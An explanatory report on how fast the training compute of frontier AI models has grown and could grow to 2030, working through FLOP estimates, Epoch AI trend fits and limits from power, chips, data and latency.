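# How fast frontier AI training compute can grow to 2030, and what could limit it

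## Training compute, growth factors and the units used to measure them

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce one AI model. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with large public databases on the subject. Whether that pace can last until 2030 depends on memory chips, factories, electricity and money, and the supply of most of these grows more slowly. Comparing them with the trend requires a common unit and a clear definition of what is growing.

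A training run is the process that produces a model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which turn text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). The parameters start at random values. During the run, chips compute the model's prediction for a passage of training text, compare it with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, likens the parameters to trillions of knobs. Turning one knob once takes only a few additions and multiplications, but a run turns trillions of them over trillions of words.

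That first phase is called pre-training. In the second, post-training, the developer refines the model's behavior and improves its coding and mathematics. Training compute covers both phases. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. This began to change around September 2024 with "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

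Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers that a computer stores as a sign, a string of digits and an exponent. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP per second measures speed, but the abbreviation "FLOPS" is used for both. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives the usual 32-bit layout as 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. AI chips mostly work with 16 or 8 bits, which is faster but less precise. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, peaks at about 1e15 FLOP per second (1e15 is a one followed by 15 zeros) in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit.

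Counting operations, rather than chips or dollars, makes training runs on different hardware comparable, because a chip bought in 2026 does several times the work of one bought in 2020. However, the count does not measure a model's quality. For example, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

### The compute identity

For anyone who knows the hardware, the size of a run follows from one multiplication:

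**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run actually achieves. It falls well short of 1 because processors spend time waiting for memory and for each other; 0.4 is a reasonable figure for a large run. Take 20 million H100s running for 300 days, or about 2.6e7 seconds:

20,000,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 2.6e7 ≈ 2e29 FLOP

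Projections for 2030 tend to reach roughly that scale, which nobody could achieve today. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that all the AI computing power sold worldwide through 2025 is equivalent to 20.2 million H100s.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is the standard unit for adding up different kinds of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* counts as 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e per chip. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in a quarter while their combined computing power doubled, so counting chips alone would have understated the growth.

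Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, but the calculation above uses the H100's 16-bit speed of 1e15 FLOP per second. A run that did all its arithmetic in 8-bit could in principle perform twice as many operations on the same chips, or 4e29 FLOP in the example, though utilization would probably drop. Estimates of the largest possible run can therefore differ by up to a factor of two depending on the precision assumed.

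When the hardware is unknown, analysts can estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of data it processed. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and about four to trace the error back through the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6e23 FLOP. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, in which case N counts only the active ones. When neither method can be used, Epoch AI estimates compute from the run's cost or the model's benchmark scores, according to Our World in Data's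 *Computation used to train notable AI models*.

### The base run

The projections start from GPT-6 Astra as the base run, rounded to 1e27 FLOP. OpenAI launched the model in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aatish Bhatia of The New York Times used Epoch AI's estimates to put the run at nearly 1e27 FLOP. In mid-2026, before the launch, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP.

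OpenAI has not published this number, but the identity allows a rough check. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, which peaks at about 2.5e15 FLOP per second per chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports, without a source, that the run lasted 90 to 120 days. At 40% utilization, 100,000 such chips would perform between 8e26 and 1e27 FLOP in that time.

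The agreement is reassuring, but Epoch AI's estimate very likely rests on the same public statements about the chips, so it is not an independent check. Assuming 30% utilization and the shorter run lowers the result to 6e26 FLOP, and assuming 8-bit arithmetic and the longer run raises it to 2e27. A factor of two either way therefore seems a fair margin. Published estimates differ by about that much even for old models. For GPT-2, released in 2019, Internazionale gives about 5e21 FLOP and Construction Physics gives 2.3e21. The large developers disclose few details of their runs, so Anthropic or Google may already have trained something bigger.

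The base run, Astra, used only twice as much compute as Grok 4 and came 14 months later. Growth of 5x a year would have produced a run 6.5 times as large as Grok 4 in that time. Both compute estimates are too uncertain to show that the trend has broken. If Grok 4 used half its estimated compute and Astra used double, the increase was eightfold. Still, a projection from Astra starts at about a third of the compute of one that extends the 5x trend from Grok 4. OpenAI's next model may close the gap, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of 400,000 GPUs for it. That many of the same chips, running for the same time as Astra's, would yield about 4e27 FLOP.

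### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

If training compute grows 5x a year, a factor-of-two error in the base run's compute shifts every later date by only about five months, whereas an error in the growth rate makes the projection less accurate each year.

The growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in one year. If it is g, the quantity multiplies by g^n over n years. Writers often express the same growth as a doubling time, which is 12 × log 2 / log g months, or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten, "OOMs") per year, which is log₁₀ g. A quantity that doubles every m months has a growth factor of 2^(12/m).

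| Growth factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 98 |
| 3.3x | 7.0 months | 0.52 | 390 |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,100 |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 0.78 | 7,800 |

Compute estimates are so uncertain that growth of 4x a year is hard to distinguish from 5x after one year. After five years, 5x annual growth yields about three times as much compute as 4x, and 32 times as much as 2.5x. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the historical trend is 4x to 6x a year, so even a forecaster who is sure the trend will continue faces an almost eightfold range after five years.

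Extrapolating at a steady growth rate has worked reasonably well over short spans. In 2024, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, a run of 3e23 FLOP from May 2020, to GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth of 4x a year would give 1e25 FLOP and 5x would give 3e25; Epoch estimated that GPT-4 actually used 2e25. The test used data that had helped set those growth rates, so it is better evidence that the trend was smooth than that it was predictable.

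The same formula can give the date when training compute would reach a given level. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 200 times the base run. Starting from September 2026, training compute would reach that level in 3.3 years if it grew 5x a year, around the end of 2029. It would get there by mid-2030 at 4x a year and in mid-2032 at 2.5x.

### One run, one company, the world

Headlines about "AI compute" growing at some rate may refer to any of four quantities, and they grow at different speeds.

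The identity gives the compute of a single training run. A company's total compute also includes research experiments and inference, which means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of this total for five leading developers, most of which rent much of their capacity. OpenAI tripled its data-center power in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew faster, about 4x a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A company can temporarily grow its largest run faster than its total compute by giving that run a larger share of the total.

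The world's compute stock is the computing power of all AI chips in existence. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Cottier's figure, published in June, was 20.2 million for chips sold through 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the stock in 2025. The base run used about 250,000 H100e, little more than 1% of the stock, for three or four months.

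New compute is the computing power of the chips sold in a given period. It has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Factory output directly determines new compute, so limits on production show up in it first.

New compute and the stock are linked in a simple way: if new compute grows at a steady rate, growth of the stock converges to the same rate. Suppose the stock starts at S, sales in the first year are a, and sales then grow by a factor g each year. After k years the stock is

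S + a × (g^k − 1) / (g − 1)

As k rises, the term with g^k dominates the total, so the stock's yearly growth factor approaches g fairly quickly. With a starting stock of 20 units, first-year sales of 10 and g = 2.5, the stock grows to 30, 55, 118, 274 and 664 over five years. Its yearly growth factors are 1.5, 1.8, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. If first-year sales were 80 instead, growth would start at 5x and fall toward 2.5x. Retiring a fixed share of old chips each year changes the yearly growth factors, but they still approach g.

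The real stock already seems close to that point. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite an Epoch AI projection that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips will double about every nine months, the same pace as new compute. At that rate, about 2.5x a year, 60% of the stock's computing power is less than a year old, so old chips offer little cushion if production stalls.

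If runs grow 5x a year while the chip supply grows at this rate, the largest run's share of the world's chips has to double every year, unless runs get longer or use their chips more efficiently. A share of about 1% can double several times, but after that a run can grow no faster than the supply of chips allows.

That supply and its use depend on four inputs. Only a few manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Chip fabrication and packaging, which turn silicon wafers into processors and join them to their memory, take place largely in the plants of one company, TSMC of Taiwan. Electric power must be both available on the grid and delivered to the data center, and new connections and power plants can take years. Companies need capital to pay for all of this well before a finished model earns anything, so growth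 also depends on how much they and their lenders are willing to risk.

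## What has driven growth of about five times a year

The 5x-a-year figure is the slope of a line that Epoch AI fitted to its training compute estimates for individual models, so it depends on which models Epoch included and how accurate the estimates are.

### Fitting the trend

Epoch AI set out its method most fully in a 2024 study. Its database covers "notable" models, meaning those with a highly cited paper, a record result on a recognized benchmark, historical importance or many users. By May 2024 it held compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010. To study the frontier, the researchers kept a model only if it was among the ten largest ever trained when it came out. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute:

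log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute in FLOP, t is the release date in years, and the growth factor is 10^b. They estimated the margin of error with the bootstrap, which meant drawing a new sample from the same models, allowing repeats, refitting the line, and doing this many times. The 90% interval is the middle 90% of the resulting slopes. It reflects how much the result depends on which models are in the sample, but not any error that shifts many of the compute estimates in the same direction.

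| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
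| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x |

The last row gives the current figure, from Epoch AI's dashboard as updated in November 2026; the others come from the 2024 study. Taking the top 5 or the top 20 models instead of the top 10 makes little difference, with growth since 2010 staying between 5.2x and 5.4x a year. The type of model and the starting date matter much more. Language models grew 9.5x a year because they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around 2020. Since then, training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year. The 4.2x figure is consistent with this because it covers all kinds of AI and starts two years earlier.

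### The slowdown after 2018

Two straight lines that meet at a break around 2018 fit the growth of frontier training compute since 2010 much better than a single line, and did so in every one of Epoch's resampled datasets. With data only up to June 2020, Epoch would have measured frontier growth of 6.9x a year, compared with the 4.2x it found after the break. Epoch's 2022 paper had already put growth among large models at only 2.3x a year from 2016 to 2022, though it defined "large" differently. In a 2023 analysis of Epoch's data, Andrew Lohn also found a slowdown after about 2017.

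The estimated size of the slowdown depends partly on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used far more compute than anything else of their time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch left them out of its 4.2x estimate. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward, and lowers the recent rate to 3.3x a year. Leaving them out but allowing a sudden jump at the break raises it to 4.8x. These choices change the estimate about as much as sampling error does.

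Epoch tentatively suggests that early deep learning used only a small part of the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build. If that is right, growth can be very fast while developers have existing hardware to spare, but must slow once they depend on new construction.

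### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, utilization and training time, so its growth factor is the product of theirs. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a log scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilization rose perhaps 1.1x a year, but Epoch left it out because estimates existed for only 22 models.

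These three factors multiply to 3.6x, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, mainly because developers often disclose only one of the three numbers. For models with all three, the product grew 4.3x. This breakdown covers the ten largest models at each date. Among the top five, the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth, which suggests that the biggest runs have relied more on bigger clusters.

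*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides a second line of evidence. It covers 500 systems that operated between 2019 and early 2025, and fits trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they first came online.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total speed (16-bit) | 2.5x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x |
| Speed per chip | 1.6x |
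| Hardware cost | 1.9x |
| Power | 2.0x |

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips that drew 13 megawatts. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. Cost and power grew faster than the number of chips because each generation of chips is more expensive and uses more electricity. But they grew more slowly than computing speed, so computation per dollar and per watt increased each year. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and one large missing system could shift these figures.

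Training compute could grow 4x or 5x a year while computing systems overall grew 2.5x, partly because company systems grew faster and partly because training runs got longer. Company systems, which perform nearly all large training runs, grew 2.7x a year, or 3.0x if each system is rated in the number format it handles fastest. Run length grew about 1.4x a year, and multiplying that by 3.0x gives 4.2x, which matches the trend since 2018. Some of the growth in system performance came from moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit and then 8-bit, and developers can make each of those moves only once.

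Existing systems also had room for larger runs. Pilz and colleagues calculated the speed that each of the largest runs needed and found that the biggest company-owned system of the time was consistently about ten times faster. The required speed grew 3.4x a year and the speed of the biggest systems grew 3.0x, a difference that could be due to chance. With a tenfold margin, a developer can enlarge its biggest run for some time without building a bigger machine, if it takes chips from other work.

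The 2025 forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* compares successive training systems and finds a similar pace. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips, with a combined 16-bit speed of 7.2e18 FLOP per second. The Stargate site in Texas was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a combined speed of about 1.1e21 FLOP per second. Speed therefore grows roughly 3.5x a year, not counting any change in how long training runs last.

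OpenAI's Astra run at that site used little more than 100,000 of those chips, with a combined speed of about 2.5e20 FLOP per second. The speed of the hardware in OpenAI's largest run therefore grew about 2.4x a year from GPT-4 to Astra. Faster chips contributed a factor of 1.7 and the use of more chips a factor of only 1.4. If the run had used all the chips planned for the site, growth would have returned to 3.5x a year.

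### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Run length is the only one of the three sources of growth with a built-in ceiling, because a run that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake one that takes too long. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. The earlier figure of 1.53x covers a longer period and a wider set of models.

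Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this argument into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a deadline T. It buys its chips when the run starts, at time S. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the run achieves

F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the amount of computation per dollar per year at time zero. Waiting raises the exponential term but leaves less time to train. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

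g × (T − S) = 1, so the best length is T − S = 1/g

The continuous rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In 2022 the authors put it at 0.28 for hardware, so that hardware progress alone would have allowed runs of 3.6 years. Better training methods also make waiting worthwhile, since a later run needs fewer operations for the same result, and the two rates add. Epoch's newer estimates are 1.35x a year for the price-performance of hardware and 3x a year for methods:

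g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40 per year

1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Most of g comes from progress in methods, which is also the least certain input, at 2x to 6x a year. This uncertainty is the main reason Epoch's interval for the longest sensible run is so wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run length keeps growing 1.4x a year, the largest runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

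The best length for a training run also depends on budget growth. If a developer must buy everything at the start, a budget that rises every year is another reason to wait, and the 2022 version of the calculation gave a best length of 6.5 months. In practice, a developer can add chips during a run. Sevilla and colleagues covered that case in a May 2026 revision, assuming that the training method stays fixed from the start, and found a best length of 10.2 months. But they kept their old rates of progress. With the newer rates for hardware and methods, and the same budget growth, their equation gives about 6.6 months.

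Developers do not choose run lengths by this formula, though it can still serve as a rough upper bound. New chip generations arrive a year or more apart, so waiting a month often doesn't get a developer better hardware. Many developers also rent their chips, and those that buy them can use them for other work after the run.

The bound is also not strict, because with g at 1.40, runs of six and twelve months both achieve about 94% of what the ideal 8.6-month run would. A developer that stops at six months loses little and releases its model sooner, which matters in a competitive market. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that runs rarely last longer than six months. Long runs are also hard to keep going. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta, training OPT on 128 servers, could not go more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

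When run length stops growing, training compute growth loses the factor of 1.4x a year that longer runs contributed. A trend of 5x a year falls to about 3.6x, and the 4x to 6x interval falls to 2.9x to 4.3x. After five years, the 5x trend would give more than five times as much compute as the slower one. If the speed per chip keeps rising 1.4x to 1.6x a year, developers could maintain 5x growth only by increasing the number of chips in the largest run 3.1x to 3.6x a year, about double the historical growth factor.

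Training runs could probably still get longer. If Astra's run lasted 90 to 120 days, according to one unsourced report, a run of 8.6 months on the same chips would use two to three times as much compute. Spread over four years, that increase would multiply training compute by 1.2 to 1.3 a year.

### The evidence since early 2025

Epoch projected training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The table extends that projection to later runs and shows how much compute each model would have used if growth from GPT-3 had been 4x or 5x a year.

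| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2e25 | 1e25 | 3e25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5e25 | 4e25 | 8e25 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 5e26 | 2e26 | 6e26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 4e26 | 1e27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1e27 | 2e27 | 8e27 |

Every model up to Grok 4 lies between the two lines. Astra is below both, at half the 4x line and about an eighth of the 5x line. Its estimate has a factor-of-two margin, so it could be on the 4x line but is very unlikely to be on the 5x line.

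Epoch's dashboard still gives 5x a year, but it could do so even if growth had slowed recently. It puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so the fit probably includes little of 2026. A line fitted over six years also changes little when recent growth slows. If models were spread evenly over the period and growth stopped in the final year, the fitted rate would fall only from 5x to 4.4x, well inside the published interval.

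Some training runs may have been larger than the largest known one. The best public guess about another 2026 model is for Anthropic's Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that training took around 1e27 FLOP. The analysis calls this roughly what the long-run trend would predict, although the estimate fits growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 much better than 5x. It also reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models.

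The quality of the data has fallen because closed developers publish so little. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the database, grades each entry by its 90% margin of error, which is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Independent errors of this size largely average out in a fit over many models, but errors that change over time can bias the estimated growth rate.

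Estimating compute from benchmark scores is one likely source of such errors. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because training methods improve, newer models reach a given score with less compute, so the method will tend to overestimate their compute. Epoch does not use it for reasoning models, so several important 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Estimates for the same model can also differ widely. Epoch's list gives 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while *Slowdown After 2028* suggests about 3e26, assuming OpenAI used 100,000 H100s.

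Developers also changed what they used compute for. In reinforcement learning, the main technique behind reasoning models, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. This helps explain why OpenAI could release GPT-5 in August 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT was about 100 times as large as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI reached that scale only with Astra, 13 months after GPT-5.

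This saving was probably temporary. Reinforcement learning started at around 1% of pre-training compute, and by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that pace it would catch up with pre-training in eight months, after which it could grow no faster than the whole training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace for only one to two years. In September 2025, Epoch correctly predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

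Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to measure. The model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15 to 35% for pre-training on the export-grade chips common in China, and at most 20% for reinforcement learning. Assuming the usual 40% for a run that was mostly reinforcement learning could therefore overstate its compute by a factor of two or more. It is also unclear which compute to count. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller one's total.

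Most research compute is not used for final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP was probably somewhat higher.

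A shortage of hardware does not seem to explain the slower growth of the largest known runs. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same year that it tripled its data-center power, to about 1.9 gigawatts according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). That is over 4e26 FLOP a month, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about five weeks or complete a run the size of Astra's in under three months. Developers that put more of their chips into a single run could therefore exceed 5x annual growth for a year or two. After that, the size of the largest run would again depend on how fast they can add hardware.

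## How a limit on supply becomes a limit on the largest training run

Chips, electricity and data are measured in different units, so to compare their supply with the trend in training compute, forecasters usually calculate the largest training run that each input would allow in a given year. The lowest figure is the limit on training compute, because a run needs all its inputs and spare electricity cannot replace missing chips.

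Epoch AI applied this method in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) and concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power as the first limit and chip production as the second. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) called it the most detailed study of the question so far.

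### From supply to FLOP

For each input, the calculation multiplies five numbers:

**largest possible run = supply in 2030 × AI's share × one developer's share × share used for training × FLOP per unit of supply**

Forecasters estimate supply in 2030 by extending today's supply at a growth rate based on manufacturers' plans, utilities' forecasts or recent trends. Supply here means the stock of chips that has built up by then and the power capacity that data centers can draw on.

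AI's share of an input's supply determines how far AI's use of that input can grow without new factories. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI-generated video, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. AI's use of packaging and HBM can therefore grow little faster than total capacity, but its use of advanced logic could grow eightfold with no new capacity if AI companies outbid all other buyers.

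Epoch projected that US data-center power capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts (GW) in 2024 to about 90 GW in 2030, and that uses other than AI would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. That remainder is very sensitive to both projections. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead, only about 11 GW would be left for AI, and at 20% a year, about 59 GW would be left.

Epoch assumed that one run could use 26% of AI's power capacity, or about 8 GW. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts once servers and cooling are included, and Epoch expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt by 2030. So 8 GW would power the equivalent of about 19 million H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, they would perform about 2.4e29 FLOP in six months.

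The size of the largest training run also depends on how long it lasts. Epoch allowed for two to nine months, and that range alone changes the result by a factor of 4.5.

### The four ceilings

Epoch did the same for chips, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays when chips have to wait for each other's results). Its ranges are 80% intervals, with a 10% chance each that the true value is below or above the range.

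| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | (depends on how the run is organized) | 3e30 to 1e32 |
| All four together | | about 2e29 |

The power range applies only if a developer can split a run among data centers in different regions. A single campus of 1 to 5 GW would allow only 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. A distributed run also needs fast links between the sites, which Epoch expected to allow 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Because a distributed run needs both power and links, Epoch used the lower of those two ceilings for it. Epoch then took the higher of the distributed and single-campus results, since a developer can choose between them.

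A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. As of 2024, reaching that size by 2030 required training compute to keep growing 4x a year. Starting from Astra's 1e27 FLOP in September 2026, reaching it by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 3.5x a year. Growth of 5x a year would lead to about 9e29 FLOP, well above the combined ceiling, so the 2024 result supports continued fast growth, but not 5x a year through 2030.

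### Working backward to a number of chips

The same chain can start from a run and give the supply it needs. For chips, Epoch assumed six months of training, 40% utilization and the H100's 8-bit speed of 2e15 FLOP per second:

2e29 / (2e15 × 0.4 × 1.6e7 seconds) ≈ 16 million H100e

Epoch rounded this up to almost 20 million. If one developer can get at most a fifth of the world's supply, a run of that size requires a total supply of close to 100 million H100e.

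The report also uses the figure of 100 million for the chips available to a single run. In Epoch's median projection, one run could use 100 million H100e by 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP. At a 26% share, that implies nearly 400 million worldwide, about four times what a 2e29 FLOP run needs. This is why chips looked less restrictive than power. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Shah and colleagues pair 100 million H100e for one run with 2e29 FLOP, but that many chips could supply more than four times as much compute.

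The projection assumed that the number of processor dies would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with memory and packaging, and that performance would improve 44% a year. Together, these rates imply that new compute would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. The actual rate since 2024, about 2.5x a year, is within that range.

If the world's stock grows at the same rate, it would pass 100 million H100e between the autumn of 2027 and early 2028, depending on whether one starts from the estimate of 20.2 million or 15 million for the beginning of 2026. By this calculation, the chips for a 2e29 run could exist well before 2030, provided that one developer could put a fifth of the world's stock into a single run.

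### Training data

To convert data into FLOP, Epoch used a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, which says that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining this with the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

C = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The largest efficient run therefore grows with the square of the data. Epoch's high estimate of the available tokens is 50 times its low one, which by this formula means a 2,500-fold difference in FLOP. This is the main reason the data range is so wide.

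Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, roughly 30 times as much as the largest known training datasets of 2024. By the formula, that is enough for 7.5e28 FLOP, less than half of the combined ceiling, so text alone would have been the tightest limit. Epoch raised the figure by adding images and video, which it thought could plausibly triple the data and so allow a run about nine times as large. This part of the estimate is weak because Epoch put the value of one image, or one second of video, at anywhere from 2 to 290 text tokens and was unsure how much such data helps a model to reason.

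Still, a data shortage would not stop a developer from training a larger model. The developer could use the same data with more parameters, at some loss of efficiency, or have an existing model write new data. Epoch estimated that writing the data might take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the compute needed for the whole project. It left synthetic data out of its range. Reinforcement learning, which became important soon afterward, also needs little text from the web.

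One omission may instead make Epoch's estimate of the data limit too high. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and these may run out of data at a tenth of the estimated compute or less. Epoch left this effect out because researchers understood it poorly. A tenfold reduction would lower the middle of the data range from about 3e30 to 3e29 FLOP, close to the power limit.

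### The latency wall

A developer cannot fix latency by buying more chips. In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens, combine their results and update the parameters before starting the next batch. Within a step, the model's layers have to run one after another, first forward and then backward, and the chips exchange results along the way. Each exchange takes several microseconds however many chips there are. A larger model needs more steps, so at some size the steps no longer fit into the time available.

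Epoch AI derived the limit in its work on data movement. A model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens needs 20N / B steps. If each of its L layers requires four exchanges per step, each lasting t seconds, then a run of T seconds can train at most

N = T × B / (80 × L × t)

With three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, the largest model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2e31 FLOP, or 100 times the combined ceiling. The 2024 report assumed larger batches and allowed for slower exchanges between servers, and even the low end of its range is 15 times the combined ceiling. Larger batches raise the limit, but beyond a certain size they improve the model less and less. Nobody outside the leading developers knows what that size is for the largest models.

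Spreading a run over more chips causes another problem much sooner. Each chip gets a smaller piece of the calculation, so it spends more time moving data and less computing. Epoch estimated that, with 2024 hardware, this would start to reduce utilization in three-month runs above 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the combined ceiling. If batches can grow as fast as a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues suggested, the threshold rises to 3e30 FLOP. The 40% utilization assumed for a 2e29 FLOP run therefore depends on larger batches, longer runs or better connections between chips. At 20% utilization, the run would still be possible but would need twice as many chips.

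### Why the combined ceiling is lower than its parts

Setting the ceiling at the lowest median estimate among the inputs overestimates the largest possible training run, because any input may turn out worse than expected and it takes only one to limit the run.

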